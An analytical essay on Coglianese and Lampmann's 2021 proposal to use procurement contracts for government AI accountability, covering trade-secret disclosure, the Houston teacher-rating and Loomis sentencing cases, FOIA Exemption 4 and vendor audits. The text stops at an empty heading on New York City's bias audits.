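# Coglianese and Lampmann's "Contracting for Algorithmic Accountability" and government purchasing of AI

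## The article and its case for governing AI through contracts

In *Contracting for Algorithmic Accountability* (2021), Cary Coglianese and Erik Lampmann argue that procurement contracts are a practical way to keep government artificial intelligence accountable. Governments in the United States acquire much of their AI through public procurement, the process of buying goods and services, from planning a purchase through bidding to managing the signed contract. The 25-page article appeared in the Administrative Law Review Accord. Lampmann was an associate at the law firm Hogan Lovells when it was published. Coglianese teaches law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania and heads its research program on regulation.

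The problem Coglianese and Lampmann address begins with a shortage of staff. Agencies use AI to rank reports of child abuse for follow-up, forecast where crime will occur and look for tax fraud, but few employ people who could build such tools, so they buy them. In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) cite a US senator's 2023 statement that over half of the AI tools in federal use came from commercial vendors. Five of the seven cities they studied could not develop any AI themselves.

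Machine learning is already opaque, and buying it from a vendor adds secrecy. It finds correlations in data, and even experts can struggle to interpret the resulting model. The vendor may then claim that the parts that can be explained are trade secrets, meaning information that is not widely known, has commercial value because it is secret, and stays secret through its owner's efforts. A person who loses a job or a benefit because of a score may have no way to learn how the vendor computed it. Coglianese and Lampmann use "accountability" to mean that a government respects the values at stake in its use of AI tools and can assure affected people and courts that this use is fair and responsible.

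### How a government purchase runs

A purchase usually begins when an agency identifies a need. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the agency may then issue a request for proposals, take responses from companies until a closing date, and enter into a contract. A specialist in one of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied told them how the city had chosen a vendor in an earlier technology purchase. Ten employees scored each vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to pick three candidates for a live demonstration. After the choice, the city and the vendor agree on a contract, often starting from templates that their lawyers have already written. A procurement officer negotiates and signs for the government.

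At the federal level, a firm can contest the process through a bid protest. A prospective bidder may challenge a flawed solicitation before the deadline, and a losing bidder may challenge the award afterwards. Coglianese and Lampmann offer this as evidence that procurement already has accountability built into it, but that accountability is mostly to competitors. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, point out that the law generally allows only rival firms to challenge contracting decisions, so a protest does not directly help someone whom a purchased tool has misjudged.

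Coglianese and Lampmann cite an estimate of about $500 billion a year for federal contracts. In *Broken Buying* (2026), Anthony Potts puts government purchasing nationwide at $2 trillion, including $1.3 trillion by state and local governments. AI accounts for only a fraction of these amounts.

### The article's scope

In their first footnote, Coglianese and Lampmann say they are writing mainly about custom digital products and analytic services that consultants provide for a specific agency need, such as choosing targets for inspection or helping to process claims. They accept that mass-market products could raise the same issues. This limit matters more now than it did in 2021, because public employees have since started using general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT.

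Coglianese and Lampmann name four issues that an AI contract should address: trade secrets, privacy and cybersecurity, auditing, and public participation. They make suggestions on each but leave the exact wording to the agency, since the right terms depend on the technology and what the agency wants it for.

### Contracts in place of blanket rules

Coglianese and Lampmann favor governing AI through contracts partly because they expect public unease about algorithms to lead to bans or sweeping statutes. They think these would deprive society of the more accurate, consistent and timely decisions that AI can support.

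Coglianese and Lampmann use an example from New York City, where a City Council member introduced a bill in 2017 that would have required every vendor that built an algorithm for the city to publish its source code. Vendors objected that this would harm their competitive position. Policy experts warned about cybersecurity and about people gaming the benefits system. A spokesperson for the mayor said that publication would violate the city's agreements and stop other companies from ever doing business with it. The city instead created a task force, partly to consider how to make technical information public "where appropriate". The task force reported in November 2019.

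The episode is weak evidence that blanket rules forfeit benefits. Many of the warnings came from the vendors and the administration that would have had to comply with the rule, and since the city never imposed it, we don't know whether vendors would have left. The episode does show that a broad disclosure mandate can fail politically. The spokesperson's remark also gives the contracting argument some support. If publishing code would have breached the city's agreements, then the city gave up the right to disclose it when it signed them, and an obvious remedy is to negotiate for that right in the next contract.

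Coglianese and Lampmann present contracting as "at least" a starting point, so they do not rule out legislation later. They claim that contracts are faster. A procurement officer can use the next contract to require a vendor to disclose a tool's basic design or test it for bias, without waiting for a legislature to act.

Later events partly support them. By mid-2024, three of the seven cities that Johnson and colleagues studied had changed how they buy AI. Many employees used documents from the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments that offers a fact sheet for vendors to complete and ready-made contract clauses. In March 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order that uses state purchasing to influence the AI market. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* (2026) contrasts the order with almost a decade of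 inconclusive argument among regulators.

Federal buyers have less freedom to set contract terms. James Goodwin and Arvind Salem, in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *FAR from the APA* (2026), explain that agencies most commonly buy AI under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal contracts. Part 12, which covers commercial products, directs agencies to buy what the market already sells where they can, and it limits their power to impose terms beyond what is customary in that market. An agency can ask for information about training data, but it is poorly placed to insist on getting it. Part 15 allows tailored negotiation but makes the purchase slower. A custom fraud-detection model, the kind of purchase Coglianese and Lampmann have in mind, seems a much better fit for Part 15 than a chatbot subscription.

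The speed of contracting is also a weakness, because officials can undo a contract term about as easily as they can write one. Jessica Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, argues that agreements between a government and a single vendor lack the public deliberation and durability of statutes, and that they bind only the parties who signed. Her main example is a deal that OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated over a few days in February 2026. By March 2 the company had announced new terms on surveillance in response to a public backlash. Tillipman also stresses that legal remedies tend to arrive long after the disputed conduct. She has in mind a vendor trying to restrain the government, the reverse of the situation in the 2021 article. Her point about durability applies to both situations, but her point about remedies applies only loosely to the article.

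### Tailoring and trial and error

Contracts can also be tailored to each use. An agency can set different requirements for a claims-processing tool and a policing tool, and it can try new terms as the technology changes. Lauren Scholz's 2023 review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, values the article chiefly for this point. Scholz describes algorithmic regulation in the United States as paralysed. Critics of broad standards say that firms cannot predict what compliance will cost, while critics of precise rules say that nobody yet knows enough about individual applications to write good ones. She thinks procurement can help overcome this paralysis because each round of bidding lets a government test terms on one use, and public disclosure lets lawmakers learn from the result. She still thinks further regulation will probably be needed.

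Trial and error works only if someone notices the error and can change the terms. City employees told Johnson and colleagues that renegotiation was uncommon, and several regretted terms they had agreed to before a tool's harms came to light. Cities had to sign before they could access systems behind a vendor's paywall, and after deployment vendors often supplied no evaluation of the tool's performance. Giulia Cusenza's *From Policy to Practice* (2025) examined publicly available state contracts for AI and found that they often failed to address the distinctive risks of algorithmic governance. The causes she lists include agencies' limited bargaining power and their reliance on generic templates. (Coglianese was the discussant for her December 2025 workshop.) States can experiment in the way Scholz describes, but this evidence suggests that many do not.

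### The spread of norms: evidence from green building

The article's most ambitious claim is that government demand changes private practice. A vendor that has to meet a standard for its public clients may find it easier to meet the same standard for everyone. The evidence Coglianese and Lampmann cite for this is a study of buildings. Lavi Ben Dor and Coglianese repeat the argument in a companion essay in The Regulatory Review, *The Procurement Path to AI Governance*, which mentions data encryption and energy-efficient building as precedents.

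In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) asked whether cities that required green construction for their own buildings led private developers to build green too. Most of these policies specified LEED, a voluntary certification scheme run by the nonprofit US Green Building Council. The data covered 735 California cities from 2001 to 2008. Cities with such policies were larger, richer and greener to begin with, so Simcoe and Toffel compared them with non-adopting cities that had similar populations and a similar share of Toyota Priuses among registered vehicles, which they used as a proxy for environmental preferences. The matched sample had 26 adopters and 180 controls.

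Adopting cities had 2.1 more private LEED registrations than their controls for each year a policy had been in force, which Simcoe and Toffel put at a 30 percent increase. Coglianese and Lampmann describe this as a greater proportion of private construction companies complying with LEED, but the study counted registrations, which are developers' declarations that they intend to certify a building. Simcoe and Toffel also looked at 80 cities that had no policy but bordered a city that did. These gained 0.15 registrations a year over their own controls, or 12 percent.

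The finding for the adopting cities is less certain than the 30 percent figure makes it seem. When Simcoe and Toffel compared cities' trends before and after a policy, the effect in the adopting cities was positive but not statistically significant. The effect was significant in the neighbouring cities, which were a larger sample.

Simcoe and Toffel advise caution about applying their findings to markets where government is a small customer, where buyers gain little directly from the standard, or where standards and technologies are already mature. Construction was a favorable case. Government paid for 26 percent of maintenance and repair construction, certified buildings commanded higher rents, and LEED was just emerging as the dominant standard. The AI market is also young, but it has no standard comparable to LEED. Coglianese and Lampmann cite an inventory of more than 150 sets of principles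 for responsible AI, and a city that writes one of these into its contracts gives other buyers no obvious standard to converge on.

The mechanism also differs. Coglianese and Lampmann expect existing vendors to extend their public-sector habits to private customers, whereas Simcoe and Toffel's evidence pointed to new specialists. More architects, contractors and others earned LEED accreditation where a city had guaranteed some demand, and private developers could then draw on their skills. The nearest equivalent for AI might be a supply of qualified algorithm auditors. The study is therefore decent evidence that public purchasing can move a young market toward a standard, but rather weak evidence that it will do so for AI. Ben Dor and Coglianese write that procurement could still succeed even if it brought reform only to the public sector.

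### Whether there is a contract to negotiate

All of this assumes that a government and a vendor negotiate. Between December 2023 and June 2024, Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchasing in seven US cities and concluded that cities most often acquire AI in other ways. City rules let employees buy anything below a set price at their own discretion, typically with a purchasing card. One city's generative AI pilot cost $5. Other tools are free or donated. Some cities "piggyback" on a contract the vendor has already signed with another government, and vendors add AI features to software a city already uses. In most of these cases, the city accepts the existing terms. The Open Contracting Partnership (2025) likewise describes public servants using "shadow AI" that their agencies never formally purchased.

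Nineteen interviews cannot establish what share of AI enters government by each route, and the researchers found their cities through personal contacts and spoke mostly to large ones. The tools bought with purchasing cards are also mostly the mass-market products that Coglianese and Lampmann set aside. Bigger purchases still go through contracts. The Federation of American Scientists calculates a median value of about $1 million in a dataset of more than 600 state contracts. The interviews therefore narrow the range of AI that contract terms can govern more than they refute the case for using them. There are exceptions, however, even in high-stakes uses such as policing, where one would want negotiated terms. Johnson and colleagues mention that the data company Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing technology as a philanthropic gift.

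Even where there was a contract, many cities could not get what they asked for. Vendors declined to give accuracy figures for different demographic groups or to say whether they would train their models on city data, often citing intellectual property. One official abandoned a purchase after a vendor called basic performance information "proprietary". Her city's policy required an AI review before approval and treated that answer as unacceptable. In cities where reviewers lacked such authority, many purchases went ahead anyway. These are only a few anecdotes, but they suggest that officials bargain better when a policy forbids them to accept less, and that contracting therefore depends on general rules more than the 2021 article implies.

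### The burden on procurement officers

Coglianese and Lampmann anticipate the objection that they ask too much of procurement officers and complicate simple purchases. They reply that public procurement is designed to involve negotiation, including over transparency, and that earlier research on algorithm contracts shows governments already refuse some vendor demands for secrecy. Officers also have experience using contracts for social goals, such as environmental standards or support for businesses owned by women and minorities. They concede that contracting is often slow and that new terms may make it slower, but they think the extra time can be worth it when the stakes for individuals and society are high.

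The reply is sound on what officers are allowed to do but weaker on whether they are equipped to do it. One procurement specialist told Johnson and colleagues, "I don't really know what the risks are to working with AI." Coglianese and Lampmann also rely on the legal scholar Ellen Goodman's view that governments have tremendous bargaining power over vendors, but the magazine article they cite adds that this is especially true of New York, because of its size and wealth. Employees of smaller cities mostly felt that they were behind. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, warns that retirements, buyouts and layoffs are depleting the federal workforce that would have to exercise this judgment.

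Price is a further obstacle. Potts describes officials who feel pressure to choose the cheapest bidder even where the law lets them pay more for better value. A vendor that charges extra for disclosure and testing could lose on price alone, unless the solicitation requires both from every bidder.

### Other views of procurement as governance

In 2021 Coglianese and Lampmann knew of only two extended legal works on buying AI. One was an article by Mulligan and Bamberger, which treats procurement as the source of the problem. Designing a system involves deciding what it should optimise, which data should train it and how it should weigh different kinds of error. Mulligan and Bamberger regard these as policy decisions, and the vendor makes them when an agency simply buys the system. Their main example is COMPAS, software that Wisconsin courts used in sentencing. The courts could not determine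 how it took gender into account, and Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that the state had deliberated about this. They want agencies to replace a "procurement mindset" with a policymaking one, which means expert deliberation, public input and reasons on the record. Coglianese and Lampmann share some of these aims, and would use contracts to require vendors to cooperate in public consultation. But most of their proposals place duties on the vendor, whereas Mulligan and Bamberger place the main duty on the agency.

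The other work was David Rubenstein's "Acquiring Ethical AI", which he summarises in *The Outsourcing of Algorithmic Governance*. He would change procurement law itself. Agencies would prepare a risk assessment before buying an AI system, and lawmakers could require them to weigh transparency, bias and security in solicitations and awards. Vendors would then compete on these points, and the agency could compare their answers. The government would raise these issues while the vendor still has rivals, which is probably when its leverage is greatest. This also eases the price problem, because every bidder faces the same questions. However, part of the proposal needs legislation, so it gives up some of the speed that Coglianese and Lampmann value.

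Albert Sanchez-Graells takes a more hostile view in *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2023), calling the hope of regulating public-sector AI by contract a "regulatory hallucination". He writes chiefly about the United Kingdom, but Orla Lynskey, in her 2024 Jotwell review, thinks his logic applies elsewhere. He objects that a purchasing office normally acts on behalf of the department that wants the tool, while regulation by contract requires it to police that department as well as the vendor. He also argues that without detailed public standards, the buyer falls back on industry standards, and the vendor ends up setting the benchmarks and controlling the self-assessments that follow.

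The second objection applies directly to the 2021 article, which recommends writing voluntary standards into contracts, including those of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society. Coglianese and Lampmann pair the standards with outside checks, so vendors would not be left to judge their own compliance, but the content of the standards would still come from outside government. Sanchez-Graells proposes an independent authority that would set mandatory requirements and decide which systems public bodies may deploy. This would cover free and donated tools, which agencies can acquire without negotiating a contract. But a legislature would have to act first, and Coglianese and Lampmann wanted to avoid that wait.

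## Trade secrets and what vendors can be required to disclose

Trade secrets matter most of the four issues that Coglianese and Lampmann want AI contracts to address, because an agency cannot explain or check a tool if its vendor is allowed to withhold everything about it. Under section 1839(3) of title 18, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), almost any kind of business or technical information can be a trade secret, including formulas, methods and computer code. The owner must take "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, and it must be valuable because people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means.

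An AI tool's source code will often qualify as a trade secret. A list of its inputs might too, because under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined*, a novel combination of facts can be a trade secret even if each fact is public.

The same section of the Code makes a contractual solution possible. Disclosing a trade secret is misappropriation only if the owner has not consented, so a vendor that agrees to disclosure when it signs the contract cannot later claim misappropriation. But once an agency publishes the information, competitors can read it and it is no longer a trade secret.

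An agency has to justify its decisions to the people they affect and sometimes to a court, but the vendor holds the information the agency needs to do so and profits from keeping it private. Coglianese and Lampmann accept that some claims to secrecy are valid, especially where full disclosure would destroy a company's competitive advantage. They object to vendors claiming that even modest disclosure would do the same. Vendors have made this claim in lawsuits over eligibility for state and local benefits, which left the governments they worked for vulnerable in court.

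### The Houston teachers' case

The clearest example is *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas. Starting in the 2011–12 school year, the district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical system licensed from the software company SAS. EVAAS compared the average growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average for that grade or course. SAS divided the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and sorted teachers into five ratings. In 2012 the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective by these scores.

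The union and nine teachers sued in 2014. SAS would not reveal its algorithms to the teachers or even to the district, and the district admitted that it neither verified the scores nor hired anyone else to do so. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than a teacher could, but still failed to reproduce the scores. Teachers also could not get a mistake corrected promptly. The district said that fixing one would require it to pay for a new analysis of every teacher, which might change everyone else's results. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith reasoned that the accuracy of one score therefore depended on the accuracy of all of them.

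The district had given teachers a general description of the method, a guide to reading their reports and a list of the students linked to them. Smith held that this was not enough. He relied on a 1982 appeal by two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. The controllers could question the laboratory's director about its methods, but they could not run their own tests because the urine samples no longer existed. Houston's teachers also had no way to check their results independently.

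Smith did not order SAS to disclose anything. He wrote that if an agency bases high-stakes employment decisions on secret algorithms incompatible with due process, the proper remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade ..." This remedy is probably the best argument for Coglianese and Lampmann's approach, because it makes the agency bear the consequences of the vendor's secrecy.

The ruling allowed only the claim about procedure to go to trial. Smith rejected the others, including a claim that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching, because the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". The case settled before trial. Loewus (2017), in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*, reported that the district agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using "unverifiable" scores as a basis for termination. The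 district had ended its contract with SAS in 2016 and had not replaced the company. In the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, the local union's president, Zeph Capo, said that the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the court's standard. Capo had a stake in the dispute, but if he was right, a disclosure clause would not have saved the program, and the district would have lost its vendor sooner.

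### The Loomis case and the balancing test

A year earlier, in State v. Loomis, the Wisconsin Supreme Court (2016) had accepted limited disclosure. Coglianese and Lampmann's sentence on this holding omits a "not", so it states the reverse. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to attempting to flee an officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. His presentence report included high risk scores from COMPAS, the sentencing software that Mulligan and Bamberger discuss. Its developer, Northpointe, treated the method as a trade secret and did not disclose how the software weighed the factors. Loomis argued that he therefore could not check whether the court was sentencing him on accurate information.

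The court replied that he could see the scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record. He could correct a wrong answer, or argue that other facts made the scores misleading. But the court barred judges from using a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. Presentence reports must warn judges that Northpointe has withheld its method and that nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin. The trial judge had said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

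Coglianese and Lampmann find it notable that limited disclosure was enough even with a defendant's liberty at stake. It was enough partly because the score had so little influence on the outcome, so the decision only weakly supports secrecy where a score largely determines the outcome, as it did in Houston.

Coglianese and Lampmann's broader point is that due process is a matter of balance. They rely on the test that Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, set out in a case about ending a man's disability benefits. A court weighs:

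- the private interest that the government's action affects;
- the risk that existing procedures will produce a wrong decision, and how much further safeguards would probably help;
- the government's interest, including the money and work that those safeguards would require.

In that case the Supreme Court reversed lower courts that had required a full hearing before payments stopped. The test makes the results of the two algorithm cases easier to reconcile. Loomis had more to lose than the teachers, but secrecy added less risk of error in his case because the judge had other grounds for the sentence.

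The vendor's interest in secrecy is not one of Powell's factors, so it matters only if it burdens the government, for example because the vendor charges more or walks away. An agency that negotiates disclosure at the start has already taken on that burden, so it would have a harder time arguing in court that disclosure is too burdensome.

### What the contract would require

Coglianese and Lampmann want the contract to oblige the vendor to supply enough information to show that the tool:

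1. has a legally valid purpose, which the vendor shows by revealing the algorithm's goal;
2. functions correctly, meaning that it does not malfunction and that validation supports its results;
3. is in use as intended.

An algorithm's goal is what it is built to predict or optimise, written mathematically as an objective function. Validation means testing how well the tool achieves that goal, usually on cases that were not used to build it. Evidence that staff use the tool as intended might be records showing that they investigate a suspicious claim before they stop payment.

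Coglianese and Lampmann argue that most of these disclosures expose no trade secrets. The government will already have described the goal in its request for proposals. Validation measures the tool's performance and does not reveal how the vendor designed it. Giving people their own data lets them look for errors without learning anything about the algorithm. The vendor can keep its source code secret, but it agrees in advance that a judge may inspect confidential material in private (in camera review) if someone sues. It also waives any trade-secret claim over the information the agency needs to show the public that the algorithm is well designed and fair.

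Prior and Rowe (2022), in *Procuring Algorithmic Transparency*, make a similar proposal for criminal justice, with disclosure terms negotiated for each purchase. There is some evidence that vendors will accept such terms. In a 2018 study, Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman used open-records requests to obtain a series of contracts for algorithmic services and showed that governments already refuse some demands for secrecy. Coglianese and Lampmann report that Brauneis and Goodman also suggested that requiring vendors to redact the specific passages they considered secret often reduced overbroad claims. An agency could copy that rule at almost no cost.

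In camera review looks like the weakest part of the proposal. In Loomis, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers. A judge reading source code alone would probably not understand it any better, and in Houston even an expert with access to code could not reproduce the scores. A contract could instead let the other side's expert examine and run the software under a duty of confidentiality.

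### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a state agency buys a tool to flag benefit claims for possible fraud. The vendor tests the tool on 2,000 past claims not used to build it, half from urban claimants and half from rural ones. Investigators check every claim and find 100 fraudulent claims and 900 honest ones in each group.

| Group | Claims flagged | Flagged and confirmed as fraud | Flagged but honest | Precision | False-positive rate |
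|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 90 | 72 | 18 | 72/90 = 80% | 18/900 = 2% |
| Rural | 180 | 72 | 108 | 72/180 = 40% | 108/900 = 12% |

Precision is the share of flagged claims that turn out to be fraudulent. The false-positive rate is the share of honest claims that the tool flags. An honest rural claimant is six times as likely to be flagged as an honest urban one. Yet the vendor could truthfully advertise that the tool catches 72 percent of fraud in both groups, so a clause that requires only "validation results" might never reveal the disparity. The contract has to name the measures and the groups. It also has to require someone to investigate claims that the tool did not flag, because otherwise nobody knows how many claims are honest and the false-positive rate cannot be calculated.

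Coglianese and Lampmann's approach would sort the information roughly as follows:

| Information | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The goal: rank claims by the chance that investigators will confirm fraud | Public | The agency chose it |
| Test method and results for each group | Public | They describe performance, not design |
| A claimant's own data | Secret, except from that claimant | The claimant can correct errors |
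| The score at which the tool flags a claim | Court only | Publishing it could help people evade detection |
| Source code and the weight of each factor | Court only | Competitors could copy them |
| The vendor's abandoned designs and work for other clients | Secret | No decision about a claimant depends on them |

### Vendors' objections to publishing results and goals

The vendor in this example would not want the public to see a precision of 40 percent, because rival firms could quote it in the next competition. Coglianese and Lampmann say that validation results presumably never reveal trade secrets because they do not show how a tool works. But under the federal definition, a trade secret must have value because competitors lack it, and a bad test result might have such value. It is uncertain whether a court would accept that argument. The waiver makes the question much less important,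 because a vendor that has agreed to publication cannot rely on secrecy even if the results would otherwise be trade secrets.

The history of COMPAS suggests that a vendor can still win government business after unfavorable evaluations of its product are published. As the Wisconsin Supreme Court recounts, a 2007 study for California's prison system found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's inmates. A second California study in 2010 found that the scale for general reoffending met the conventional standard but the scale for violence did not. Wisconsin still chose COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012. The court also cites an analysis of 10,000 defendants in Florida by the news organization ProPublica, which found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk far more often than white ones. Northpointe, the vendor, disputed the finding. Outsiders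 could debate COMPAS's performance without seeing its formula, which supports Coglianese and Lampmann's view that performance data often matter more than code.

The goal can be harder to disclose than it sounds. In a footnote, Coglianese and Lampmann concede that an objective function may have proprietary parts, such as additions for regularization. Regularization discourages a model from fitting quirks of the data it learned from, and a simple version looks like this:

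objective = prediction error + λ × complexity of the model

The algorithm looks for the model that minimizes this sum, and the developer chooses λ, the weight given to complexity. Coglianese and Lampmann would have the vendor disclose the core of the function that relates to the government's goal, or at least agree to in camera review of the rest.

That works for the complexity term, which is mostly an engineering choice, but the error term can contain policy. If the fraud tool treats a missed fraud as five times as bad as a false accusation, that ratio reflects a decision about how many honest people the state should investigate, and a vendor could call it proprietary. The contract should count the ratio as part of the core and state what the tool actually predicts. "Fraud" in the training data may mean "cases that past investigators confirmed", and if they looked harder at rural claims,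 the tool will learn to do the same. Coglianese and Lampmann say the goal will never be the result of a firm's business judgment. This is plausible for the goal as the agency words it in its request, but less so for the quantity the vendor ends up optimising.

The scheme is hard to apply to general-purpose language models because they have no single goal to disclose. Developers train them to predict text and then adjust them to follow instructions, but knowing this does little to show whether a model can summarise disability files accurately. The article mainly concerns custom tools and does not resolve this problem. An agency could apply the three showings to each use of the model by stating the purpose, testing the model on its own past files, and keeping records of what staff asked and what the model produced. This moves much of the work from the vendor to the agency. The test results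 may also stop being valid when the vendor updates the model, so advance notice of changes and access to a fixed version may be more useful for these products than disclosure of an objective function.

### Contesting a single decision

Validation measures how a tool performs across many cases, but a person in court usually wants to know whether it was wrong about them. In the invented example, a flagged rural claimant could point out that most flags in her group are mistaken. That is a good reason for the agency not to treat a flag as proof, but it does not prove that her own flag is a mistake. Northpointe acknowledges the same limit in its guide to COMPAS, which describes risk assessment as a prediction about groups, not individuals.

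Her own data would help if it contained an error, but in Houston it would not have been enough to check her score, because each score also depended on the results of other teachers' students. The Texas district court treated whether SAS had calculated a score correctly by its own method as a separate question from whether that method measured good teaching, and validation mainly addresses the method. The teachers won on the calculation, which they had no way to verify. The three showings might therefore not have satisfied the court unless the evidence of correct functioning covered individual scores.

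An agency that uses a tool for decisions as serious as dismissal would therefore be wise to ask for more than the article proposes. It could require the vendor to recalculate a disputed score at a fixed price or let an independent expert reproduce it. The article's terms seem closer to sufficient where a score only prompts a human investigation, as in the fraud example, because the claimant can contest the investigator's evidence rather than the score.

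### When the contract is silent

Even when a contract has no disclosure clause, the federal Freedom of Information Act gives anyone who requests agency documents a right to them, whether or not a decision has affected that person. Bloch-Wehba (2020), in *Access to Algorithms*, values this because it lets journalists and the public take over some of the work from litigants, who are often poor. But the Act's Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that they obtained from someone else.

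A Supreme Court ruling made this exemption easier to use. A South Dakota newspaper, the Argus Leader, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store took in food-stamp payments. Several courts of appeals had held that such information was confidential only if its release was likely to cause the business "substantial competitive harm". In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, Justice Gorsuch (2019) rejected that requirement for the Court because it isn't in the statute. He held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and provides it to the government under an assurance of privacy. He left open whether the assurance is necessary.

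A vendor that never publishes its accuracy figures can argue that they are confidential without proving that their release would harm anyone. It can do so even if the contract doesn't mention confidentiality, because under the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, an assurance of privacy can be implicit, for instance if the agency has a long history of protecting similar information. Under the same guidance, information is not confidential if the agency notified the vendor beforehand that it would publish the information. One sentence in the contract giving that notice could therefore determine whether the public sees the accuracy figures.

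Standard commercial software licences typically let the customer run the program but give no right to its source code, and they often require the customer to protect the vendor's confidential information. An agency that accepts such terms unchanged has probably given the express assurance of privacy that helps a vendor's information qualify for withholding under Exemption 4.

Requests under state and local records laws can face a more basic obstacle, which is that the government may not have the information. When the Houston teachers' union requested information about EVAAS under Texas law, the district refused, partly on the ground that it did not have the information, which SAS had never handed over. A contract clause permitting disclosure would have helped the union only if another clause had required SAS to give the district the documents.

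## Audits, impact statements, data protection and public participation

A vendor could meet every disclosure term in its contract without ever having looked for problems in its tool. Coglianese and Lampmann therefore suggest that procurement officers consider requiring an algorithmic impact statement, in which the vendor would:

1. state the purpose of using AI;
2. identify technical, transparency, equity and other problems to avoid;
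3. explain how it will address those problems and manage the risks.

Coglianese and Lampmann refer to "contemplated" uses of AI, which implies that the vendor writes the statement before the agency starts using the tool. For the fraud tool in the invented example, the vendor might write that the tool ranks claims for human investigators and could flag too many honest rural claimants. It might promise to compare urban and rural false-positive rates every three months, and to retrain the tool if the rural rate is more than twice the urban one. These promises are specific enough for the agency to check, unlike a promise to take fairness seriously.

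The idea comes from management-based regulation, which Coglianese and David Lazer described in 2003. The government requires a firm to plan for its own risks, act on the plan, check the results and make corrections, instead of prescribing a technology or setting a limit on harm. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, explain that governments use this approach for food safety and chemical plants because facilities vary too much for one set of detailed rules. They think the same is true of AI.

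The evidence that such planning works is mixed. Coglianese and Crum cite research that found less toxic air pollution in states with pollution-planning laws, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food producers had to plan for hazards. But in 2021 Coglianese and Lampmann cited research by Coglianese and Jennifer Nash that found compliance management systems had little discernible effect. This may be because a regulator enforces a planning law, while a firm can run a compliance system that no outsider ever examines. Pollution and illness are also easier to measure than unfair scores, so a bad plan for an AI tool could go unnoticed for longer.

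Coglianese and Lampmann would have the vendor write the impact statement. Brazil, Singapore and Canada have instead made government agencies assess certain AI tools before acquiring them, according to *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024). The legal scholar Andrew Selbst warns that impact assessments depend on firms' willing cooperation, which their incentives can undermine. It would probably be best for the vendor to write about the model it built and for the agency to write about the model's use, because the agency knows whether its caseworkers are likely to treat a flag as proof of fraud.

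### How the audits would work

Coglianese and Lampmann want regular audits, perhaps once or twice a year, that start from the impact statement and related records. The agency or a third party would conduct the audits, and the contract would require the vendor to cooperate fully.

Auditors check repeatedly whether the vendor and its tool still meet the contract's standards, whereas a vendor might validate the tool only once, before launch. The fraud tool might pass validation in January, but by December the mix of claims could have changed and the vendor could have skipped its quarterly comparisons. An auditor who started from the impact statement would ask to see those comparisons.

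An auditor can also question the plan itself. Coglianese and Crum discuss a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian at night in Arizona in 2018. They suggest an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have called for more testing at night.

Coglianese and Lampmann expect audits to cover ethics as well as statistics. This is feasible, at least in theory, since *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) includes criteria for auditing hiring tools that cover governance, risk assessment and a statistical test for bias.

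Coglianese and Lampmann do not say what should happen when a vendor fails an audit, although they acknowledge that contract terms do little if vendors ignore them. A contract could give the vendor a deadline to fix the problem, then let the agency withhold part of its payment, suspend the tool and finally terminate the contract. The smaller penalties may matter most, because an agency that relies on a tool every day will hesitate to cancel it.

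### The comparison with financial auditing

Coglianese and Lampmann compare AI audits to financial audits. Outsiders cannot see inside a company, just as they cannot see inside an algorithm, so an independent auditor gives them reasonable assurance that the company's financial reports contain no material misstatement. Coglianese and Lampmann hope an AI audit profession will develop its own credentials, standards and disciplinary procedures.

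The comparison with financial auditing better describes what AI auditing might become than what it is now. Financial auditors work from established accounting rules, while an AI auditor may have to decide what to measure and how much unfairness is acceptable. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that New York City's rules for auditing hiring tools leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

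Coglianese and Lampmann cite research on why good accountants do bad audits, which describes their incentives to produce favorable results and the effect of unconscious bias. AI auditing could inherit these problems. They say they have "no illusions" that audits will be a panacea, especially if the vendor pays for them. They also warn of "pencil whipping", in which a vendor completes the paperwork without attending to the problems. An agency could reduce the conflict of interest by choosing and paying the auditor itself. This need not cost much more overall, since a vendor paying for the audit would probably add the cost to its price.

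### New York City's bias audits

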